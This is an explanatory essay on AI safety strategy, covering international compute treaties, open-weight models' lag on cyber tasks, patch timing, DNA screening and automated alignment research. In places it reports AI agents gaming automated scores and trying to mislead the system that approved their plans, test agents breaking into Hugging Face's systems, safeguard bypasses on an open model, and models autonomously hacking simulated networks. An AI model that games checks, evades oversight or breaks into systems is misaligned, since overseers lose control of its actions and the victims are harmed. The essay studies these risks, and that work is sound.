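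Regulators could lower the limits to keep pace. But they would also have to shrink the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored, from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. They would eventually have to monitor personal computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible. A sudden discovery might leave regulators no time to adjust. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

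The draft therefore also restricts research. It would stop people from developing better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue. If these rules slowed progress from 3x a year to 1.2x, the dangerous AI in the example would take fifty years to fit under the limit instead of eight.

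American and Chinese officials would verify the research rules by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organizations. The leading AI companies had roughly 5,000 technical staff in 2025, and perhaps only hundreds of them were critical to the most advanced work. Such controls have some precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, and in the 1990s an international center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. But a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice, and the treaty's limits on chips would not stop them.

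This is Carlsmith's main reason for doubting that a halt could last for decades. He calculates that if algorithms keep improving at close to 3x a year, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He compares the problem to the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated for years with a huge secret program. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithm research everywhere would itself be frightening.

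Carlsmith still expects that a large coalition could limit computing power enough to prevent a world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps considerably longer. That would be enough time for his own plan, in which AIs do most of the alignment research, but probably not for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. He expects it would take more than a decade to find safe ways of enhancing human brains, raise people with those enhancements and wait for them to solve alignment. Running copies of human brains on computers could be faster, but he thinks that technology is still far away, and by one estimate, fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

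### Holdouts, deserters and the end of the halt

Yudkowsky asked what Critch's network of emitters would do to countries that refused to take part, and the same question applies to a treaty. Under the draft, countries that stay out can't buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them tries to build superintelligence anyway, members begin with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to other measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Carlsmith says more explicitly that the last resort is a cyberattack or a military strike. He suggests that members might build approved data centers in places that are easy to attack, so that each government knows it could stop the others from cheating. He also warns that a strike could start a war between great powers.

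The draft treaty leaves existing chips in use, so a country that broke it might be able to build a superintelligence quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to replace them. They decided against this because AI that people already use safely is valuable, and because they trust good monitoring to catch a violation in time.

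Scher and colleagues would lift the halt only under demanding conditions, such as an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. Unlike the delay from destroyed chip factories, the halt would end only when people decided to end it, but they could decide badly. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders who suspect a secret project might abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

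The timing that Scher and colleagues propose also conflicts with Carlsmith's argument in *AI for AI safety* that a short slowdown does more good once AIs can speed up safety research. They want governments to stop before anyone trains an AI that can automate AI research, because inspectors would then have to supervise everything that existing AIs do as well as the training of new ones. In August 2025, they judged that existing AIs were not obviously capable enough to need this supervision, but that judgment becomes less reliable each year, which weakens their plan.

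### Banning AGI but keeping tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a more selective ban in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). As Carlsmith describes it, Aguirre would have people give up AI systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and build "tool AI" instead. A program can be far better than any engineer at finding software flaws without being able to do anything else, and a general assistant can be useful without acting on its own. Most of the proposed narrow defenses could therefore continue under the ban.

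Aguirre's enforcement would also work partly through the chips, which could report their location, connect only to approved machines and limit how fast they run an AI. Carlsmith agrees that tools could provide many of the benefits of more dangerous systems, but he expects people to lose more than Aguirre hopes. He regards both tool AI and a global pause as intermediate steps. A permanent ban would need permanent enforcement and the power to carry it out. If safe superintelligence offers something that tools can't, people would also have to give that up forever.

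### If alignment is solved but AGI spreads

A restriction might still be necessary even if alignment is solved. Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world of obedient AGIs in which the danger grows as more people own one. Suppose that each owner has a 1% chance per year of ordering an AGI to take over. Five owners would have a 37% chance of getting through twenty years without an attack, while a hundred owners would have the same chance of getting through one year.

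Herd expects the worst AGI owner to attack first, since decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction. One commenter objected that if the first attack wins, a well-meaning owner could also win by attacking first and preventing anyone else from building an AGI, so such a pivotal act can't be as difficult as Herd claimed. Herd agreed that the attack and the pivotal act would take the same abilities, but answered that the danger was that decent owners would delay the pivotal act until it had become bloodier or someone worse had acted.

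He found no complete solution in the discussion. He thinks the world could survive for a while with a handful of AGIs under a few governments, as it has so far survived with nine nuclear powers. He hopes the first owners will recognize the danger, declare a moratorium on further AGIs and use their own to enforce it. If they also shared the benefits widely, other governments would have less reason to resist.

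Another commenter wanted governments to agree on a treaty before anyone has such an AGI. He pointed out that a pivotal act would be illegal, that no AI company had shown signs of planning one, and that the United States had not stopped the Soviet Union from getting the atomic bomb. A third commenter thought a pause could last for decades if governments monitored advanced chip manufacturing and locked new AI chips much as Buterin suggests. Herd doubted that such locks would hold against a government that possessed the chips. He also thought the world probably already had enough chips for AGI, once algorithms improved.

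Anyone who accepts Herd's premise that the first attack probably wins should therefore want a restriction, even if they are optimistic about alignment.

### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their treaty. They propose to build up to it in stages, starting with measures that make each side's AI work more visible to the other. Governments have given up weapons they already had. Under a 1922 naval treaty, the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, one of the main models for the proposed AI treaty, did not prevent India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring them. An AI treaty would have to do better, because a single failure could be fatal.

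Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people. That mobilization shows what countries can do once they recognize a threat, though the Allies had an enemy they could see. Carlsmith expects political will to change as AI transforms more of people's lives and evidence of the danger accumulates.

He also thinks people exaggerate how strongly each country's interests push it to race. In his example, extinction has a 50% chance if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival is racing, your country does better by racing too. If the rival holds back, the better choice depends on how bad a world led by the rival would be. Suppose your government values a world it leads at 1, extinction at 0 and a world led by its rival at *v*, and mutual restraint leads to something halfway between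 the two countries' preferred worlds. Racing is then worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.45(1 + *v*), so holding back is better whenever *v* is above about 0.11. The government would gain by breaking the agreement only if it considered its rival's victory nearly as bad as extinction.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Each player cooperates if it expects the other to, so a country that announces its rival will surely cheat may help to make that true. But the example applies only if both governments believe the risk is high, because one that doesn't will race whatever the other does.

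### Concentrated power and lost benefits

A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence would give somebody a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because on the present course between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. But their treaty would start with a two-member council, the United States and China, each with a veto over the technical body that sets the rules for everyone.

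Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, worries more about how development would resume. Within one country, a regulator can approve a company's AI without building any itself, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft, but rival countries have no neutral regulator. American developers would have to explain their most valuable secrets to an agency with Chinese staff, and any leak could speed up a hidden project. Governments might avoid this by merging their work into one international project, but that would put the world's most powerful technology under a single authority. Scher and colleagues include a project of roughly this kind among their conditions for ending the halt. Carlsmith also thinks advocates of restraint have been too quick to dismiss the possibility that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian countries.

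Delay does harm even if nobody abuses the treaty. Safe superintelligence might prevent deaths from disease and reduce other dangers to humanity. Carlsmith puts those other dangers at about 0.1% a year, which adds up to roughly 5% over a fifty-year halt. If the halt reduces the risk from AI from 50% to 10%, it is well worth it, but if the risk from AI was only 1% to begin with, the halt adds far more danger than it removes. He thinks a delay of several years would probably be worthwhile, because early alignment research should reduce the risk faster than other dangers add to it. He objects to advocates who would accept nothing less than a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus, however much harm waiting does.

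### What defenses do for a restriction

Defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks would reduce this drawback by making the world safer while it waited. They might also help the treaty last, since governments facing a biological crisis would find it harder to maintain inspections and might be tempted to seek a more powerful AI to end the crisis. AI tools could also help with verification, for instance by checking a rival's data center without revealing its secrets to the inspectors.

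Some defenses, however, would make enforcement harder. Carlsmith discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others in which countries restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. He thinks the arrangement would be unstable, partly because it would fail if countries learned to protect themselves from sabotage. Improvements in computer security that keep criminals out of hospital networks could also protect an illegal data center.

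Defenses could also weaken the demand for a restriction by making people complacent, the same effect that cancelled their benefit in the earlier model. Companies could point to patched software and screened DNA orders as proof that the problem is under control, although neither limits what they may train. Carlsmith calls political will the first and most central bottleneck for serious restraint, so complacency could matter a great deal.

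How much it matters depends on which disasters the defenses prevent. Suppose the yearly rates start, as before, at 10% for catastrophe and 5% for a solution, and the only possible solution is a treaty, which becomes likelier in proportion to the number of frightening but survivable incidents. A defense that prevents four-fifths of those incidents but only a fifth of the catastrophes would reduce the chance that a treaty comes first from 33% to 11%. A defense that prevents a fifth of the incidents and half of the catastrophes would raise it to 44%.

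Nobody has measured these effects, and frightening incidents are not the only way to persuade a government. An AI that finds thousands of flaws in a country's power grid helps defend it, and also provides a warning if the AI's operators publish the findings. The objection that defenses breed complacency is a weak reason to leave hospitals and power stations exposed, but a better reason to report near misses and keep asking for a treaty while the defenses appear to be working.

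## How long defenses hold as AI improves

If narrow defenses last only a few months, people will need an alignment solution or a treaty almost immediately, but if the defenses are permanent, enough of them might make both unnecessary. Most of the evidence on how long defenses last comes from computer security, where attackers and defenders already use AI and researchers test new models every few months.

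### The adaptation buffer

Attackers rarely get a new AI capability first. A leading company develops it at great expense, and other groups match it later for much less. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

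In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues for using this time to build defenses instead of trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands forever. Governments can keep track of the most advanced AI at any moment because training it takes enormous computing clusters. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching it keeps falling. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

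She suggests that companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities and by forecasting dangerous ones earlier, for example by measuring how much an AI helps people with a risky task. She warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if operators of critical infrastructure are slow to change how they protect it.

Whether defenders keep up depends on how quickly they adapt. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every six months and becomes widely available five months later. If defenders need four months to prepare for each one, they are always ready in time. If they need eight months, each new capability leaves them exposed for three months, so they are exposed half the time. If they need eleven months, they are never fully protected, even though they eventually deal with every threat.

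Preparation can include more than blocking attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. The paper divides adaptive measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these might be a law that deters the criminal, a filter that blocks the attack, and backups that let doctors keep working.

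Cheaper training helps the leaders as well as everyone else. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect lets more groups train an AI of a given quality, and the performance effect lets each group train a better AI with the money it already has. A company that spends a hundred times as much as its competitors can therefore stay ahead even as they gain its old capabilities. At the rate of progress Carlsmith assumed for secret projects, those competitors would need more than four years to match the company's current model. In practice, the delay is much shorter because some well-funded developers give their models away.

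### How far open models trail the leaders

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer can't recall it, and users can often remove its safeguards. The buffer for a capability therefore ends no later than the release of an open-weight model that has it, and could end sooner if someone stole the original model.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Developers can't tune their models as easily for private tests.

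The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models at cyberattacks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The easiest tasks suit someone with general technical knowledge, and the hardest usually require over ten years' experience in security. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind.

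AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of security knowledge or persistence. Most open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

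A newer estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of AISI's range. It puts the scores of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind those of the leading closed models.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | Average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
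| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The gap also varies by skill. Z.ai claims that its GLM-5.3 slightly outperformed Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding and confirming software flaws (84.5% to 83.8%), but did much worse at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified these scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which another Chinese open-weight model also did much worse than the leaders on offensive tasks. If this pattern holds, the ability to find flaws spreads before the ability to exploit them, which gives defenders somewhat longer than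 the overall scores suggest.

Attackers pay less once an open-weight model is available. AISI estimates that a long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, compared with $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

### How fast AI attackers improve

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. For example, it estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded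 even that faster trend.

These estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how much better the newest models are. AISI also capped the amount of text each model could process, which made the results comparable but understated what the models can do. Still, the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

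The faster trend helps explain why the buffer shrank. At one doubling every eight months, a lag of six to ten months leaves open models about 0.8 to 1.3 doublings behind. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months leaves them about 0.9 to 1.5 doublings behind. So open models may be no closer to the leaders in capability, even though they catch up to a given level sooner. A hospital still has less time to install a patch, and installing it takes as many days as before.

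AISI built harder networks as the models improved. Its hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI planted no way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without human help. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

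| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI calls this a rapid advance since April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

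Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to detect and respond to intruders. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one important Windows protection, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But AISI thinks that larger budgets, better tools or human guidance could have improved the models' results. The test shows that AI can find its own way through a hardened network, but it gives little evidence of how often an alert security team would stop it.

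Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. It expects open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Better detection might explain some of that increase, but attackers are probably also using AI more.

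### Finding a flaw and closing it

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it released the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, to give them a head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, the researchers wrote that models with similar capabilities had arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

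Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic and were writing about a competitor, so they had a commercial reason to stress the danger. Their timing is still reasonably close to the independent estimates of four to seven months. OpenAI also favored defenders when it released GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

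A head start protects people only if engineers fix the flaws and users install the fixes. AI can help engineers write the fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* describes a 2025 contest, run by the American military research agency DARPA, in which seven teams' AI systems searched software for 70 flaws that the organizers had planted. Together they found 54 and patched 43, or 61% of the planted flaws, at about $152 per fix. Real flaws may take longer to fix, since a program's maintainers have to check that each patch doesn't break something else.

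Installing patches often takes longer than writing them. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after patches became available to fix half of the critical vulnerabilities it studied. About 8% were still open after a year. Attackers were known to be exploiting the vulnerabilities in the study, so organizations had more reason than usual to hurry.

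To compare the two intervals, suppose the share of systems still unpatched after *t* days is exp(−0.69(*t*/55)^0.68), a curve that passes through both of Verizon's figures. Defenders get a new model on day zero and use it to find a flaw. Attackers get a comparable open-weight model either four or seven months later.

| Time to find the flaw and release a patch | Systems still exposed after 4 months | Systems still exposed after 7 months |
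|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 17% |
| 60 days | 47% | 25% |
| 90 days | 62% | 30% |

If the patch takes 60 days to release, nearly half the systems are still vulnerable when attackers catch up after four months. Three more months would cut that share to a quarter. But if every organization installed the patch within a day of its release, all the systems would be protected about two months before attackers caught up, even with only the four-month head start. Faster patching can therefore do more than a longer delay in releasing AI models. The example optimistically assumes that attackers can't find the flaw before they get the open-weight model.

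A published patch can also help attackers, because it reveals what was wrong. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. With flaws like these, defenders are exposed from when the fix is published until it is installed, and the months of head start before publication no longer matter.

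The NCSC now advises organizations to install patches within hours, not days. Its *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* tells them to expect many patches as developers deal with decades of accumulated problems. Many organizations will struggle to patch that quickly. A company can update an office laptop overnight, but a hospital may have to test a patch before installing it on equipment that keeps patients alive. Some old devices no longer get patches, and the NCSC wants organizations to replace them or take them offline if they are exposed to the internet.

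### Screening DNA orders and catching epidemics early

DNA screening is a defense that AI weakened and researchers then repaired. AI tools can now design proteins that might work like the known dangerous ones that screening software looks for, but have quite different sequences. Wittmann and colleagues tested how well the software detected such proteins in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in 2025.

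Researchers used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing tens of thousands of variants on a computer, and ran the sequences through four screening programs. One program missed more than three-quarters of the variants. The researchers worked with the software's makers on updates before publishing. Afterwards, the programs still missed an average of about 3% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function.

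This is a success for defenders, who found the weakness and mostly fixed it before anyone was known to have exploited it. But the fix helps the software recognize particular kinds of redesign, so it may need another update as design tools improve. The researchers used a computer to predict which variants would work and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed sequences were dangerous.

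Clean indoor air needs no such updates, so it should hold up better as biological design improves. Early detection can also work against unfamiliar diseases if laboratories sequence all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for known germs. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American research project, does this with wastewater from a limited number of places. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also tests volunteers and aircraft wastewater at some international airports. An outbreak that starts elsewhere may spread for some time before either program detects it.

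Clean indoor air is further from full deployment. In 2023, the American engineering society ASHRAE published Standard 241, which sets out how much clean air a building needs to reduce airborne infection. Building owners have to follow it only if a government or a contract requires it. Partial coverage would also reduce transmission much less than Buterin's estimates assume. If clean air cuts transmission fourfold but reaches only the places where a quarter of infections happen, total transmission falls by 19%. Even with his other two measures fully in place, a person with measles in a population without immunity would still infect two or three others, so the outbreak would keep growing.

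### Whether technology favors attackers in the long run

Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) argues that new technology rarely changes the balance between attackers and defenders for long. He points out that weapons have improved enormously over the past six centuries, yet the rate of deaths in war has fluctuated widely with no clear long-run trend. Computers have also become vastly more powerful without making it impossible to do business online. Attackers and defenders usually get the same technology, and each responds to the other.

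A stable average can hide a long and dangerous adjustment. In the fifteenth century, improved cannon could break castle walls that had held off armies for generations. Engineers responded with low, thick, angled fortifications, but these took decades to spread. An average over several centuries would not show the cities that fell in the meantime. Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Tabarrok, because countries have mostly avoided attack by threatening to retaliate, and no country can reliably block a large strike. The historical record also can't include a war that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

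Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when both sides invest more, this can help attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a small army can't guard a long border, so an invader can go around it. If both armies grow enough, the defender can cover the whole border. They apply similar reasoning to software flaws.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. If the defenders fix every flaw they find, the attackers are left with an average of 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws to exploit.

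| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only attackers find |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better tools make this program more dangerous until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. AI systems found 37% of the planted flaws in an earlier round of the DARPA contest and 77% in the final. If attackers and defenders both found real flaws at those rates, attackers would have about 23 usable flaws at the first rate and 18 at the second. The contest rates may not apply to ordinary software, but they suggest the worst period could pass fairly quickly for programs that defenders search thoroughly.

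As in Shulman's race to discover dangerous technologies, defenders must be nearly perfect if one miss can cause a disaster. The model is too pessimistic if both sides use similar AI, because they tend to find the same flaws and defenders can remove them first. It is too optimistic about organizations that are slow to install patches and programs that gain new flaws with every update.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument gives a reason to expect lasting gains from finding and removing flaws if defenders keep investing. The argument applies less well to engineered pathogens, because a program has a limited number of flaws, while an attacker designing pathogens may have far more options than defenders could ever prepare for one by one.

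### When the attacker has the better AI

Most of this evidence concerns people misusing AI, and the rest comes from agents much less capable than the AGI that Yudkowsky fears. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument. She writes that people have often adapted to criminals' use of new tools but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Even present agents can be hard to contain. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

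The adaptation buffer assumes that defenders get the best AI before attackers do. If the first unaligned AGI appears inside a leading company, the newest model is the attacker, and people may have to defend themselves with older models they trust. The attacker would then have the lead of several months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model seven months older could handle tasks only about a third as long.

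## Whether people can check AI-made safety research

A few months of protection are more useful if AI systems can do a lot of alignment research in that time and people can tell the good results from the bad. Christiano expects people to be able to tell, because he thinks checking research is much easier than doing it. In the summer of 2026, two groups gave research tasks to the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One group could score every attempt automatically, and the model beat experienced safety researchers. The other had chosen questions that only people could judge, and the model wrote two papers that experts firmly rejected.

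### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could fix ten kinds of bad behavior that researchers already know how to measure.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
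| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or secretly to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
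| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of success instead of the user's real aim |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to retrain a small open-weight model. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data, so any improvement had to come from the method. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five tests, and the agents read one another's results before trying again.

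A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 60% to 80% closed half of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores using a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would get 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. They also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

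The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. Their top methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. When an automated auditor tried to provoke the bad behavior in conversation, the retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

All these extra tests concerned the failure that the agents were trying to fix. They show that a fix for deception also reduces deception in unfamiliar conversations, but not that it prevents an eleventh kind of failure that nobody has measured. Even the narrower result depended on careful preparation by people. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the fixes survive extensive later training on other tasks, which companies normally do before releasing a model. Their blog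 post about the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title leaves out "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had written a paper about at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

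The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how well they worked, whereas the agents could try again after every score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Picking the best of roughly 150 scored methods also inflates the agents' result. If all 150 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Luck of that size couldn't explain the difference on deception, but learning from failed attempts might explain much of it. Researchers at leading companies might also have produced stronger ideas.

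In a better-matched experiment, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. On problems like these, people contributed more by building the tests than by suggesting what to try. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

An automatic score also gives agents a reason to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In a few, it had tried to mislead the system that approved its plans. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the researchers reported. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and much of the checking. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that this system caught, so the true figure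 could be higher.

The experiment closest to the plan for automated alignment research used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on the automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for so little data, though Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that provided the final score.

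Two other projects on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog had similar successes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. Each of these tasks had a numerical score that the agents could try to improve.

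### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do without such a number. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble what a model was built to handle. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra computing power for experiments and internet access. The answers weren't online, so the agent could not look them up. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

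The agents reviewed the literature and completed all the engineering, which included repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' hypotheses. But the finished papers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, and both reviewers confidently rejected them.

The agents misjudged how much evidence a conclusion needs. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned to explore for about 40 hours but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in the first fourteen hours and then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called this "a huge leap".

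The same mistake could be disastrous in a safety assessment. An agent might try six ways of finding hidden goals in a new model, find none, and report that the model has none. That conclusion could be wrong even if every experiment was real and every number correct.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. The agents gave up their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a better design, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

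The AI reviews somewhat support Christiano's claim, since the models were better at criticizing the papers than at improving them. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. Human reviewing is unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues got more reliable judgments from reviewers who had spent months on the same question, but there will be no such reviewers when an AI moves on to questions no person has studied.

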